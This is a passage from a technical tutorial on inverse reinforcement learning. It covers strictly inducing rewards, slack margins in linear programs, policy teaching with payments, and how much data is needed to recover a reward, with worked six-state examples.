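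A designer can easily produce such a tie by accident. If s1 in the six-state example had two buttons that both led to A and the expert always pressed the left one, no values of rA, rB and rC could make the agent prefer the left button. Often this does no harm, and the designer can treat the two buttons as one action. The tie matters if the model leaves out a real difference between them, for example if the right button uses more power or makes more noise. The designer can then let the reward depend on the action, or add the missing consequence to the state so that the two actions lead to different states.

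### States the agent never reaches

A different obstacle arises when the designer judges a policy only by its value from a fixed starting state. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states, left and right, and two actions. The agent starts in the left state and never reaches the right one. The designer wants the policy that takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. No reward can make this policy better than one that takes the second action in both, because the two policies behave identically in the only state the agent visits. Making the reward depend on the action does not help, because the agent never acts in the right state.

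A formula makes this precise. Let σ differ from the expert policy π only by taking action a in state s. Then

V^π(start) − V^σ(start) = N · (Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, a)),

where N is the discounted number of visits that an agent following σ makes to s. If the agent never reaches s, N is zero, and the difference is zero under every reward. If the expert reaches s with some probability, so does σ, because the two policies are the same until the agent arrives there. The expert policy can therefore be the only optimal policy from a fixed start only if it reaches every state that offers a choice.

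The usual training methods for neural networks raise the same issue, because they maximise the average value over a set of starting states. Stachurski and colleagues ask when a policy that is optimal from one state must be optimal from all of them. One sufficient condition, in the finite case, is that the policy can eventually get from any state to any other. A policy that is optimal from one state must also be optimal from every state it can reach from there, so if it can reach every state, it is optimal from all of them.

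If no policy can reach a state, the action chosen there has no effect, and the designer can drop the requirement. The designer must be more careful with a state that the expert avoids but other policies can reach. In the earlier example with x, y and z, the expert never visits y, but the agent's best action in y determines whether leaving x is worthwhile. A designer who does not care what the agent does in y must still make the best plan through y worth less than staying in x. To control the behaviour in y as well, the designer can start some training runs there, which makes N positive.

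### Randomised experts

No reward can make a policy that mixes actions the only optimal one. Suppose that the expert in s1 goes to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, where both probabilities are positive. The value of s1 is then the average

V(s1) = p · Q(s1, A) + (1 − p) · Q(s1, B).

If the mixed policy is optimal, neither action value can exceed V(s1). Since V(s1) is an average of the two action values, both must equal it. Always going to A, always going to B, and every other mixture of the two are therefore also optimal. In the geometric picture of Kim and colleagues, a mixed policy lies between corners of the shape, and if it is a furthest point in some direction, the corners on either side are equally far in that direction.

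This is a problem for a designer who wants a patrol robot to be unpredictable. In the six-state example, a coin toss between A and B is optimal only if rA and rB are exactly equal. If rA is higher by even 0.01, always going to A is the only optimal choice in s1.

One solution is to move the randomness from the policy into the environment. If the robot observes a coin toss before it chooses, and the state includes the result, then the policy "go to A after heads and to B after tails" is deterministic, so the action-copying reward strictly induces it. Rewards that depend only on the destination would still fail, because they would have to make A better than B after heads and B better than A after tails. Another solution is to add a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, which can make a randomised policy the only optimum. The section on language models covers this approach.

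### Rewards limited to given features

Many designers cannot set the reward of each state separately and have to build it from a fixed list of features. The reward is then R = Φw, where the table Φ lists the features of each state and the designer chooses only the weights w. Substituting this into the matrix condition gives

F(s, a) Φ w ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a.

The geometry is the same as before, but the points F(s, a)Φ now lie in a space with one dimension per feature. Reducing the number of dimensions can bring the origin into the hull. Suppose the only feature in the six-state example is brightness, which is 3 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. Choosing A over B requires a weight of at least zero, while choosing B over C requires a weight of at most zero. Only a weight of zero satisfies both, and it makes every policy optimal. If the brightness were 3, 2 and 1, any positive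 weight would strictly induce the expert policy.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a feasibility test for linear MDPs, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of given features of states and actions. They study an attacker who alters a learner's rewards to make it follow a target policy, over tasks with a fixed number of steps. The test looks for the feature weights that give the largest margin ε satisfying

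Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

at every step, for every state that the target policy visits and every other action a. Call the largest achievable margin ε*. The attacker can make the target policy strictly optimal in the states it visits exactly when ε* is positive. If ε* is negative, some other action is better than the target action whatever weights the attacker chooses. If ε* is exactly zero, the best the attacker can achieve still leaves a tie, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count this as failure because the learner cannot tell the target policy from its competitors.

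The attacker must also keep the weights within a fixed size and leave the reward for the target policy's actions unchanged, so that the attack alters no rewards while the learner follows that policy. The second constraint is why ε* can be negative. A designer who sets all the rewards does not have this constraint and can always reach a margin of zero by setting every weight to zero. The designer's ε* is therefore never negative, and a strictly inducing reward exists for the states in question if ε* is positive, while the given features cannot produce one if it is zero.

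## Writing the strict condition as a linear program with slack

The usual way to compute a strictly inducing reward is to solve a linear program. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear quantity, such as a weighted sum of the rewards, subject to linear equalities and inequalities. The matrix condition suits this method because each product F(s, a) · R is a weighted sum of the rewards. A linear program can constrain a quantity to be at least 0 but not strictly greater than 0, so designers require each product to be at least ε, a positive number called the slack.

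### Why strict inequalities do not fit

Solving a linear program means finding the best point in a region. Strict inequalities exclude the region's boundary, so if points keep getting better as they approach the boundary, no best point exists.

Suppose the designer of the six-state example wants the smallest rewards that satisfy rA > rB > rC, with size measured by the L1 norm, |rA| + |rB| + |rC|. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 have size 2, and rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 have size 0.2. The designer can make the size as close to zero as they like, but only the all-zero reward has size zero, and it makes all eight policies optimal, so there is no smallest strictly inducing reward. If the designer replaces "greater than" with "at least", the program has a solution, but it is the all-zero reward.

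In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell make a related objection to simply requiring a unique optimal policy. This requirement rules out the all-zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it.

With slack, the condition becomes

F(s, a) · R ≥ ε for every state s and every action a other than π(s).

The region now includes its edge, and even there the expert's action is strictly better than the alternatives. The list has to exclude the expert's own action, because comparing that action with itself gives F = 0, and 0 ≥ ε is false.

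The change excludes no policy if the designer can choose rewards of any size. A finite MDP has finitely many inequalities, so under a strictly inducing reward the products F(s, a) · R have a smallest value g > 0. Multiplying all the rewards by ε/g makes the smallest product exactly ε and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Since the action gap is γ times F(s, a) · R, a slack of 2 guarantees an action gap of 1 when the discount factor is 0.5.

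### Other meanings of slack

The word "slack" has two other common meanings in optimisation, and both are easy to confuse with the required margin ε.

A slack variable measures how far a solution exceeds a requirement. Solvers use it to turn an inequality into an equation. For example, F(s, a) · R ≥ ε becomes F(s, a) · R − z = ε with z ≥ 0. The designer chooses ε, and z follows from the solution. If F(s, a) · R is 3 and ε is 1, then z is 2.

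Slack can also mean a permitted violation. This sense is familiar from support vector machines, which classify points by finding a hyperplane that separates two groups with a wide margin. A soft-margin version would require only

F(s, a) · R ≥ 1 − ξ

and charge a penalty for each ξ above zero. If ξ is below 1, the expert's action is still strictly better. A ξ of 1 allows a tie, and a larger ξ allows another action to win. Komanduru and Honorio formulate IRL as a support vector machine but use hard margins, which leave ξ out, so no reward that satisfies their constraints contains a tie.

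Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, also use slack in the permissive sense. They infer rewards from recorded demonstrations, and their slack parameter limits how far the expert may fall short of optimal according to the data. They allow a shortfall to account for errors in estimating from the data and to include rewards under which the expert is only nearly optimal. Raising this parameter admits more rewards, which is the opposite of the effect of raising a required margin.

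The two senses are opposite ends of one scale. The same framework can learn from people who choose the better of two recorded runs, with a parameter that caps how much more reward the rejected run may receive than the preferred run. Kim, Zhang and colleagues let this parameter be any real number, and a negative value requires the preferred run to receive more reward by a margin.

### Three ways to set up the program

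If a reward function satisfies the condition with slack ε, multiplying the reward by ten raises the slack to 10ε without changing the agent's behavior. A slack of 1,000 is therefore no stricter than a slack of 0.001 unless something limits the size of the reward. The three common forms of the program handle scale differently.

One form fixes ε and optimises something else, such as the cost of the rewards or their closeness to an existing reward function. If the designer also limits the rewards, the program may have no solution. Even then, a reward within those limits might strictly induce the policy with a smaller ε.

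Another form makes ε a variable and maximises it:

maximise ε

subject to F(s, a) · R ≥ ε for every state s and every action a other than π(s),

and −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for every state s.

Without the limit Rmax, doubling a strictly inducing reward would double ε, so ε would have no maximum. The all-zero reward satisfies the constraints with ε = 0, so a solver always returns an answer. The designer must therefore check that ε is positive before using the reward. If the maximum ε is 0, no strictly inducing reward exists.

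*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes a policy for which the largest possible ε is 0. An agent can stay or move in each of two states, and the target policy is to stay in both. The two products F(s, a) · R are (r1 − r2)/(1 − γ) and (r2 − r1)/(1 − γ). They always sum to zero, so they cannot both be positive. The feasibility test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues in the previous section also maximises a margin, but it limits the feature weights instead of the rewards. Abel and colleagues use a margin in their algorithm for sets of acceptable policies, and a later section describes that algorithm.

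The remaining form, which Komanduru and Honorio propose, fixes the margin at 1 and looks for the smallest reward:

minimise ‖R‖₁

subject to F(s, a) · R ≥ 1 for every state s and every action a other than π(s).

Here ‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm. The number 1 is arbitrary, since any other positive number would only rescale the solution. The program needs no limit on the rewards because it already makes them as small as possible. It has no solution if the policy has no strictly inducing reward. Minimising the L1 norm also tends to produce sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. Komanduru and Honorio use the norm in their bound on how much data the method needs, which the next section covers.

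Maximising the margin and minimising the reward are the same problem if both use the same measure of size. Suppose the smallest reward with a margin of 1 has size m. Dividing that reward by m gives a reward of size 1 with a margin of 1/m. No other reward of size 1 can have a larger margin, because scaling it to a margin of 1 would give a reward of size less than m.

The two programs can give different solutions when one limits each state's reward and the other minimises the sum of the absolute rewards (the L1 norm). Suppose s3 in the six-state example offered a choice between A and C, and the expert went to A from all three choice states. With every reward between −1 and 1, rewards of 1, −1 and −1 for A, B and C give the largest margin. Minimising the L1 norm gives 0.5, 0 and 0, which rewards only A. Both reward functions are strictly inducing in this altered example, but the sparse one is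 easier to read.

### Ng and Russell's program

The best-known linear program for IRL requires no margin. Ng and Russell's program, as Komanduru and Honorio present it, is

maximise Σ min F(s, a) · R − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F(s, a) · R ≥ 0 for every state s and every action a other than π(s),

and −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for every state s.

In each state, the minimum over the actions other than the expert's is the margin between the expert's action and the best alternative. The objective sums these margins over all states, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on large rewards.

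The minimum and the penalty's absolute values are not linear, but a linear program can express both with two extra variables for each state. The first variable must be no larger than any of the products F(s, a) · R in that state. The designer maximises the sum of these variables, so at the optimum each one equals the smallest product in its state. The second variable must be at least R(s) and at least −R(s), and the penalty applies to it in place of |R(s)|.

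The Gradient explains the reasoning behind the objective. A large lead clearly separates the expert policy from its competitors, the penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states, and the limit on the rewards prevents arbitrarily large leads. But a large total lead does not guarantee a lead in every state.

In the six-state example, F(s, a) · R is 2(rA − rB) in both s1 and s2, and 2(rB − rC) in s3. Let the rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let λ = 1. The objective is then

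2(rA − rB) + 2(rA − rB) + 2(rB − rC) − |rA| − |rB| − |rC|

= 4rA − 2rB − 2rC − |rA| − |rB| − |rC|.

Each term in the objective involves only one reward, so we can optimize the rewards separately and then check the constraints. Raising rA from 0 to 1 adds 4 and incurs a penalty of 1, so the best value is 1. Lowering rB from 0 to −1 adds 2 and incurs a penalty of 1, so the best value is −1. The same calculation gives −1 for rC. These values satisfy rA ≥ rB ≥ rC, so the program's only solution is (1, −1, −1).

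This is the inferred reward from the earlier example in which an agent lost 10 by going to C. Its leads are 4 in s1, 4 in s2 and 0 in s3, for a total of 8, and subtracting the penalty of 3 gives a score of 5. The strictly inducing reward (1, 0, −1) has a lead of 2 in each state and a penalty of 2, so it scores 4. Lowering B's reward increases the leads in s1 and s2 and reduces the lead in s3. The program selects the reward with a tie in s3 because the larger leads in the other two states give it a higher score.

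Changing λ does not reliably remove the tie:

| λ | Solution (rA, rB, rC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | (1, −1, −1) | B and C tie in s3 |
| exactly 2 | many, including (1, −1, −1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 0) | depends on which solution the solver returns |
| between 2 and 4 | (1, 0, 0) | B and C tie in s3 |
| above 4 | (0, 0, 0) | all actions tie |

At exactly 4, rB and rC are 0 and rA can be anything from 0 to 1, so B and C still tie.

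Ties might seem too rare to worry about. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a single action is generically the best one in each state, which means that ties are exceptional among all possible rewards. If someone drew the rewards at random from a continuous range, ties would almost never occur. A linear program, however, does not draw at random. When its objective is linear and its region is bounded, at least one corner of the region is among the best points. The region 1 ≥ rA ≥ rB ≥ rC ≥ −1 has four corners:

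(1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1).

Each of them contains a tie, because the three rewards can only be 1 or −1. So whatever linear objective the designer chooses, at least one of the best solutions contains a tie.

A tie in the solution also leaves no room for error in the transition probabilities. Suppose one in 100 moves from s3 to C actually ends in A, but the estimated probabilities don't include this. Under the rewards (1, −1, −1), going to C is worth −0.98 in the true environment, more than the −1 for going to B, so the agent departs from the expert policy. Under (1, 0, −1), going to B is worth 0, so the expert's choice remains clearly better.

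Komanduru and Honorio compared their program with Ng and Russell's on 60 randomly generated environments, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each. Both programs used estimated transition probabilities, and each resulting reward was checked for whether it made the expert policy optimal under the true ones. With enough data, the program with a margin of 1 succeeded in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often. Ties are a plausible cause of the gap, but the experiments did not separate their effect from that of other differences between the programs. All the environments had a strictly inducing reward by construction, so the comparison does not cover cases where the program with a margin has no solution.

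### Adding a margin to the example

The smallest repair to Ng and Russell's program is to replace the 0 in its constraints by ε. In the six-state example, with λ = 1, B's reward must now exceed C's by at least ε/2. The best values of rA and rC are still 1 and −1, and rB is as low as the margin allows, which gives

(1, −1 + ε/2, −1).

With ε = 1, the solution is (1, −0.5, −1), which gives leads of 3, 3 and 1. As ε rises from 0 to 2, B's reward rises from −1, the same as C's, to 0. When ε is above 2, the program has no solution with rewards between −1 and 1.

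Maximising the smallest lead gives the end of this range directly. The constraints are 2(rA − rB) ≥ ε and 2(rB − rC) ≥ ε. Adding them gives 2(rA − rC) ≥ 2ε, and since rA − rC is at most 2, ε is at most 2. It reaches 2 only when rA = 1, rC = −1 and both constraints hold with equality, so the only solution is (rA, rB, rC) = (1, 0, −1).

With a margin of 1, the constraints are rA − rB ≥ 0.5 and rB − rC ≥ 0.5, so rA − rC ≥ 1. Since |rA| + |rC| is at least rA − rC, the L1 norm being minimised is at least 1. It equals 1 only if rB = 0, and then rA = 0.5 and rC = −0.5.

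| Program | Solution (rA, rB, rC) | F(s, a) · R in s1, s2 and s3 | Optimal deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, λ = 1 | (1, −1, −1) | 4, 4, 0 | 2 |
| The same with ε = 1 | (1, −0.5, −1) | 3, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Largest smallest lead | (1, 0, −1) | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Smallest L1 norm, margin 1 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The last two solutions differ only in scale, so an agent that maximises its reward perfectly behaves the same under both. The smaller lead in the last row does not make the reward less reliable, as long as any errors in the rewards shrink by the same factor.

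### Paying an agent to follow a policy

The scale of rewards matters when the agent already has preferences of its own. Zhang and Parkes study policy teaching, in which an outside party, such as a teacher or an online shop, offers payments to change an agent's behaviour. The outside party cannot rescale the agent's own rewards, so its payments must be large enough relative to them. In their example, a five-dollar discount would not change the behaviour of someone buying a car.

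If the outside party knows the agent's own rewards, it can solve a linear program that fixes ε and minimises the expected discounted payments. The agent maximises the sum of its own reward and the payment in each state. Payments cannot be negative, and their expected total cannot exceed a budget. For the combined reward, the program requires F(s, a) · R ≥ ε for every action outside the target policy. Zhang and Parkes call this a strictness condition and say the agent prefers the target policy with slack at least ε. They add it to avoid ties in which the agent may choose another policy. If the program has no solution, no payments within the limits can "ε-strictly" induce the target.

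The six-state example shows why a cost-minimising program needs the strict condition. Suppose the agent starts in s1 and its own rewards are 0 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C. Without payments, it goes to B from every choice state. The outside party wants the agent to follow the expert policy, so the payments must make A more attractive than B. Without slack, the cheapest solution is a payment of 1 per step in A, which makes A and B equal, so the agent may still go to B.

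With ε = 0.1, the payment rises to 1.05, and A is strictly better. The expected discounted cost from s1 is also 1.05. If the budget were 1.02, the program would have no solution for ε = 0.1 but would have one for ε = 0.04. The failure at ε = 0.1 would therefore show only that the budget is too small for that margin.

A companion paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), covers an outside party that has no fixed target. It has its own reward function and wants the agent to follow whichever policy serves that function best, among those it can afford to induce. The program must now choose the policy as well as the payments. It does so with a variable X(s, a) that equals 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The strictness condition becomes

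V(s) − Q(s, a) + εX(s, a) ≥ ε for every state s and every action a.

For the chosen action, V(s) equals Q(s, a) and X is 1, so the condition reduces to ε ≥ ε and always holds. For any other action, X is 0, so the chosen action's Q-value must be higher by at least ε. The action gap is therefore at least ε, whereas the linear program for a fixed target guarantees a gap of only γε for the same ε.

Having to choose the target policy as well makes the problem much harder. Zhang and Parkes prove that it is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They tested their program on an example in which a child walking home from school would rather stop at the park, and the parents offer incentives to come home. Problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds on a 2008 desktop computer, and those with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. A designer who can name the target policy in advance needs only a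 linear program.

Slack also helps when the outside party does not know the agent's own rewards. The party can guess them, offer payments that would induce the target policy with slack ε if the guess were right, and observe what the agent does. If the agent does not follow the target policy, the guess was wrong. Every reward function within a certain distance of the guess is also ruled out, because the slack ensures that the same payments would have induced the target policy under those rewards too. Each failure therefore eliminates a region of at least a minimum size, so the process ends after finitely many rounds. Without slack, a failure might eliminate only the guess itself.

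This gives the outside party a reason to choose guesses and payments with as much slack as possible. Zhang and Parkes maximise the slack minus λ times the L1 norm of the guessed rewards, to discourage large rewards that only increase the slack. The penalty alone cannot fix the scale of the rewards, because slack and norm grow at the same rate. In the six-state example, rewards of t, 0 and −t have a smallest lead of 2t and an L1 norm of 2t. The objective is then 2t(1 − λ), which grows without limit as t increases if λ is below 1 and is negative for every positive t if λ is above 1. Zhang and Parkes also assume an upper limit on the agent's rewards, which keeps the program bounded. In their tests, maximising slack for both the agent's observed policies and the target took fewer than seven rounds on average at every problem size.

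Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) return to a fixed target in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*. They again use a linear program if the agent's rewards are known. If the rewards are unknown, they learn from the agent's responses to payments.

### Margins in a policy's total value

A designer can also place the margin on the value of whole policies. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) calls a policy ε-robust optimal if its score, the long-run average reward per step, is at least ε higher than that of every other deterministic policy. The paper studies someone who tampers with an agent's environment, but the definition applies equally to a designer who adjusts a reward legitimately. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the definition to discounted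 rewards, where the score is the expected discounted total from the start multiplied by 1 − γ.

Taken literally, the definition requires comparing the target policy with every other policy, which gives |A|^|S| − 1 constraints for |S| states with |A| actions each. Lemma 1 of the original paper reduces this to |S||A| − |S|, because it is enough to compare the target with its one-step deviations.

The previous section showed that, when optimality means doing best from every state, a policy is the only optimal one if it beats all its one-step deviations. Lemma 1 adds that its margin over those deviations also holds against policies that differ from it in several states. This is less obvious, because such a policy might recover in one state part of what it loses in another.

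A short argument rules this out. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state, so the target is optimal if it scores higher than each of its one-step deviations. Suppose a policy σ departs from the target in several states, and consider a smaller problem where the agent can choose only between σ's action and the target's action in each state. If reversing any one departure lowered the score, σ would score higher than all its one-step deviations in the smaller problem. It would then be the only optimal policy there and would score higher than the target, which is impossible because the target is optimal. At least one departure can therefore be reversed without lowering the score. Repeating this step leaves a policy with a single departure and a score at least as high as σ's. That policy scores at least ε below the target, so σ does too.

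A margin in total value differs from a margin in action value because an agent visits some states more often than others. By the earlier formula, a one-step deviation reduces total value by the difference in action value between the two actions, multiplied by the deviating policy's discounted visits to the state. A small loss can therefore come from a small difference in action value or from a state the agent rarely visits.

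Suppose the agent in the six-state example starts in s1 or s2 with probability 0.495 each and in s3 with probability 0.01. The rewards (1, 0, −1) give an action gap of 1 in every choice state, but going to C from s3 lowers the expected total by only 0.01. If the designer instead maximises the smallest loss in expected total from any one-step deviation, with rewards between −1 and 1, the solution is about (1, 0.96, −1). Each deviation then loses about 0.02, twice the previous minimum, but the action gap in s1 and s2 shrinks from 1 to about 0.04, while the gap in s3 grows to 1.96.

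Which margin is more useful depends on how the agent is likely to go wrong. A margin in total value helps when the agent stops learning once its total is close enough to the best possible one. The action gap matters more when errors in estimated action values could reverse the order of two actions.

Rakhsha and colleagues use the same relationship to calculate how much an existing reward must change. Suppose the designer leaves the rewards for the target's actions alone and lowers only the rewards for other actions. The reward for taking action a in state s must then fall by

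max(0, (score of the deviation − score of the target + ε) / (visits to s)),

where both scores and the visits refer to the original environment. Each one-step deviation uses only one action outside the target policy, so the designer can calculate each reduction separately. Such a change is always possible because the reward may depend on the action. It need not be the smallest one that works, since the designer could also raise the rewards for the target's actions. Rakhsha and colleagues find the smallest change by minimising the distance from the existing reward subject to the margin constraints. This is a linear program if the distance is the largest single change or the sum of all changes.

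If every deviation must lose at least 0.1 in expected total value, the tied rewards (1, −1, −1) need a penalty only for choosing C in s3, because the choices in s1 and s2 already meet the requirement. A penalty of 0.3 is enough if the agent starts in each choice state with probability 1/3, but it must be 10 if the agent starts in s3 with probability 1/100.

### Choosing a reward by its lead over random behaviour

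Kim, Zhang and colleagues address degenerate rewards without requiring a margin for each action. Their method works offline, using a fixed set of recorded expert trajectories, and cannot try new actions in the environment. It first estimates the set of rewards, all between −1 and 1, under which the expert is optimal or nearly optimal. Linear constraints define this set, so a linear program can search it. The set always contains the all-zero reward, and if the expert's permitted shortfall from optimality is too small, only trivial or degenerate rewards may remain.

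To choose a single reward from the set, they maximise the expert's lead over a policy that is known to be worse:

maximise r · (d_E − d_sub).

Here r lists the rewards for each state and action, and d_E and d_sub are the occupancy measures of the expert and the worse policy. For the worse policy, the paper suggests one that chooses all actions with equal probability, because it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions have the same expected reward. In the paper's experiments, a few random trajectories were enough to find a non-degenerate reward.

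This criterion excludes the all-zero reward whenever some reward in the set puts the expert ahead of random behaviour. It does not exclude ties. Suppose the agent in the six-state example starts in each choice state with equal probability and the reward depends only on the destination. The expert's lead over random choice is then

(2rA − rB − rC)/6.

With the constraints rA ≥ rB ≥ rC and rewards between −1 and 1, the rewards (1, −1, −1) give the largest lead, so B and C tie in s3 again. Apart from a constant factor, the objective is Ng and Russell's without the penalty. In general, the expert's lead over another policy is a weighted sum of differences in action value, so a large difference in one state can compensate for a zero in another.

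Kim, Zhang and colleagues allow rewards that depend on the action. These give the program more ways to separate the expert's action from the others, but the criterion still does not require the expert's action to have a positive lead in every state. A designer who needs the exact policy can keep the criterion and add the constraints F(s, a) · R ≥ ε. In the example, setting ε = 1 changes the solution to (1, −0.5, −1), and the expert's lead over random choice falls only from 0.67 to 0.58.

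## How large the slack must be

Any positive slack is enough for an agent that receives exactly the rewards the designer chose, acts in exactly the environment the designer modelled, and maximises perfectly. Often at least one of these conditions fails. A sensor may misreport the reward, the designer may have estimated the transition probabilities from data, or training may stop before the agent reaches the maximum. The slack the designer needs then depends on the size and kind of the error.

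### Errors in the rewards

Suppose that the reward the agent receives in each state differs from the designer's by at most δ. A policy's value is a discounted sum of rewards, so it moves by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

The same limit applies to the optimal action values. Each is the highest total that any policy can earn after the action in question, and if none of those totals moves by more than δ/(1 − γ), neither does the highest. In the worst case, the expert's action loses this amount and the best alternative gains it. The expert's action is therefore certain to stay ahead if

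action gap > 2δ/(1 − γ).

In the six-state example, rewards of (1, 0, −1) and a discount factor of 0.5 give an action gap of 1, so the bound guarantees the expert policy for any δ below 0.25. A direct calculation raises this limit to 0.5. The agent goes from s1 to A as long as A's reward is higher than B's, and a tie arises only if the errors lower A's reward by 0.5 and raise B's by 0.5. The general bound is lower because it also allows for an error in the reward of s1, even though that error affects both actions equally.

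For rewards that depend only on the state, the products F(s, a) · R give the exact limit. F(s, a) does not depend on the rewards, so errors of size δ can lower the product by at most δ times ‖F(s, a)‖₁, the sum of the absolute entries of F(s, a). The expert policy stays the only optimal one as long as δ is below the smallest value of

F(s, a) · R / ‖F(s, a)‖₁

over all states and alternative actions. In the example, each F has the entries 2 and −2 and each product is 2, so the limit is 2/4 = 0.5.

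A discount factor close to 1 makes the general bound much stricter for a given action gap, because small errors add up over many steps. With γ = 0.99, the gap must exceed 200δ. In the six-state example the gap also grows, to 99, so the bound still allows errors of up to 0.495. The action-copying reward, which gives 1 for each of the expert's actions, has a gap of 1 at every discount factor, so with γ = 0.99 the bound covers only errors below 0.005. Errors of 0.005 can change the policy. If the expert's action and the alternative lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent never leaves, an error of −0.005 per step in the expert's part and +0.005 in the other cancels the gap.

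Doubling all the rewards doubles the gap, but this helps only if the errors stay the same size, as with a sensor that has a fixed amount of noise. If the sensor is always off by 5%, the error doubles too.

### Errors in the transition probabilities

A designer who estimates the transition probabilities from data gets an estimate F̂(s, a) in place of the true F(s, a). Komanduru and Honorio measure how well a problem withstands such errors with a number β. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward function R* satisfies

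‖R*‖₁ = 1 and F(s, a) · R* ≥ β > 0 for every state s and every action a other than the expert's.

Every problem with a strictly inducing reward meets this condition for some β. Because the size of R* is fixed at 1, the largest possible β depends only on the environment and the expert policy. In the six-state example, the largest β is 1, which the rewards (0.5, 0, −0.5) achieve.

The program in question is the one that minimises ‖R‖₁ with a margin of 1, now applied to the estimates. Let R̂ be its solution, and suppose that every entry of F̂ is within η of the true entry. The theorem states that if

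η ≤ β(1 − c)/(2 − c)

for some c between 0 and 1, then R̂ has a margin of at least c in the true environment: F(s, a) · R̂ ≥ c.

The proof starts with the effect of the estimation error on a given reward. Each entry of F is off by at most η, so replacing F̂ with F changes the product with R̂ by at most η‖R̂‖₁. The program guarantees F̂ · R̂ ≥ 1, and therefore

F · R̂ ≥ 1 − η‖R̂‖₁.

A small reward thus limits the damage, and the next step is to show that R̂ is small. By the same argument, R* has a margin of at least β − η under the estimates, since its size is 1. Dividing R* by β − η gives a reward with a margin of at least 1 and a size of 1/(β − η). This reward satisfies the program's constraints, and R̂ is the smallest reward that does, so ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − η). Substituting this into the inequality above gives

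F · R̂ ≥ 1 − η/(β − η) = (β − 2η)/(β − η),

and the right-hand side is at least c exactly when η is at most β(1 − c)/(2 − c).

With c = 0, the permitted error is β/2. Komanduru and Honorio present this case as their main result, but it guarantees only weak optimality, because a margin of 0 allows ties. Any error smaller than β/2 leaves a positive margin. An error of β/3 can reduce the margin from 1 to no lower than 0.5, and an error of β/11 can reduce it to no lower than 0.9.

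Requiring a margin of 10 instead of 1 would not help, because the solution and the effect of the estimation errors would both be ten times as large. The designer cannot protect against errors of this kind by raising ε alone and has to collect better data or change the problem so that β is larger.

In the earlier example, one in 100 moves from s3 to C ends in A. A designer who overlooks these moves has F̂ = (0, 2, −2) for the choice in s3, while the true value is (−0.02, 2, −1.98). The error η is 0.02 and β is 1, so the theorem guarantees a margin of 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The rewards (0.5, 0, −0.5) have an actual margin of 0.98, almost exactly the guaranteed value.

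### How much data the designer needs

The theorem turns into a sample size once we know how fast the estimates improve. Komanduru and Honorio show that if every transition probability is within x of the truth, every entry of F̂ is within 2x((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)² of the true entry, where n is the number of states. The error x shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples m. With k actions, the program returns a weakly consistent reward with probability at least 1 − p if

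m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/p).

Here α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching any given state one step after the start. For fixed γ, α and p, the requirement is of order (n²/β²) log(nk). Halving β quadruples the requirement, which grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This is again the requirement for weak optimality. A margin of 0.5 requires reducing the error from β/2 to β/3, which takes (3/2)² = 2.25 times as many samples. A margin of 0.9 takes about 30 times as many.

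In the published version of the paper, Komanduru and Honorio sharpen the bound for environments in which each action can lead to at most d next states, replacing n² with d². If α and β stayed the same, a robot that can only move to neighbouring cells would need hardly more data on a large map than on a small one. But α has to fall as the map grows, because the probabilities of reaching the different states cannot add up to more than 1.

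A designer usually does not know β in advance but can check the computed reward R̂ afterwards, because the first inequality in the proof involves only η and ‖R̂‖₁. If ‖R̂‖₁ is below 1/η, the reward is strictly inducing in the true environment, with the same probability that the error estimate η is correct. A very large R̂ is a warning that β is small and the data may be insufficient.

In their 2021 paper, Komanduru and Honorio study the minimum amount of data any method needs. They construct a family of problems with two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action has slightly different probabilities in each problem. They choose these probabilities so that each problem's reward works only for that problem. When n is large, no method can identify the right problem more than half the time with fewer than about n log n samples. This bound assumes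 that β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^1.5 as n grows. For smaller β, the bound is of order log n/(n²β²).

Both bounds contain 1/β², so at least on this family, no program can avoid this rapid growth as β shrinks. The dependence on n is much less certain because the two bounds differ by a factor of about n⁴.

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, extend the method to states that can be any number between −1 and 1. They write the reward and the transition probabilities as sums of standard functions, such as sines and cosines, and keep only the first K terms. Their linear program minimises the L1 norm of the reward's coefficients and requires a margin of 1 at a finite grid of states.

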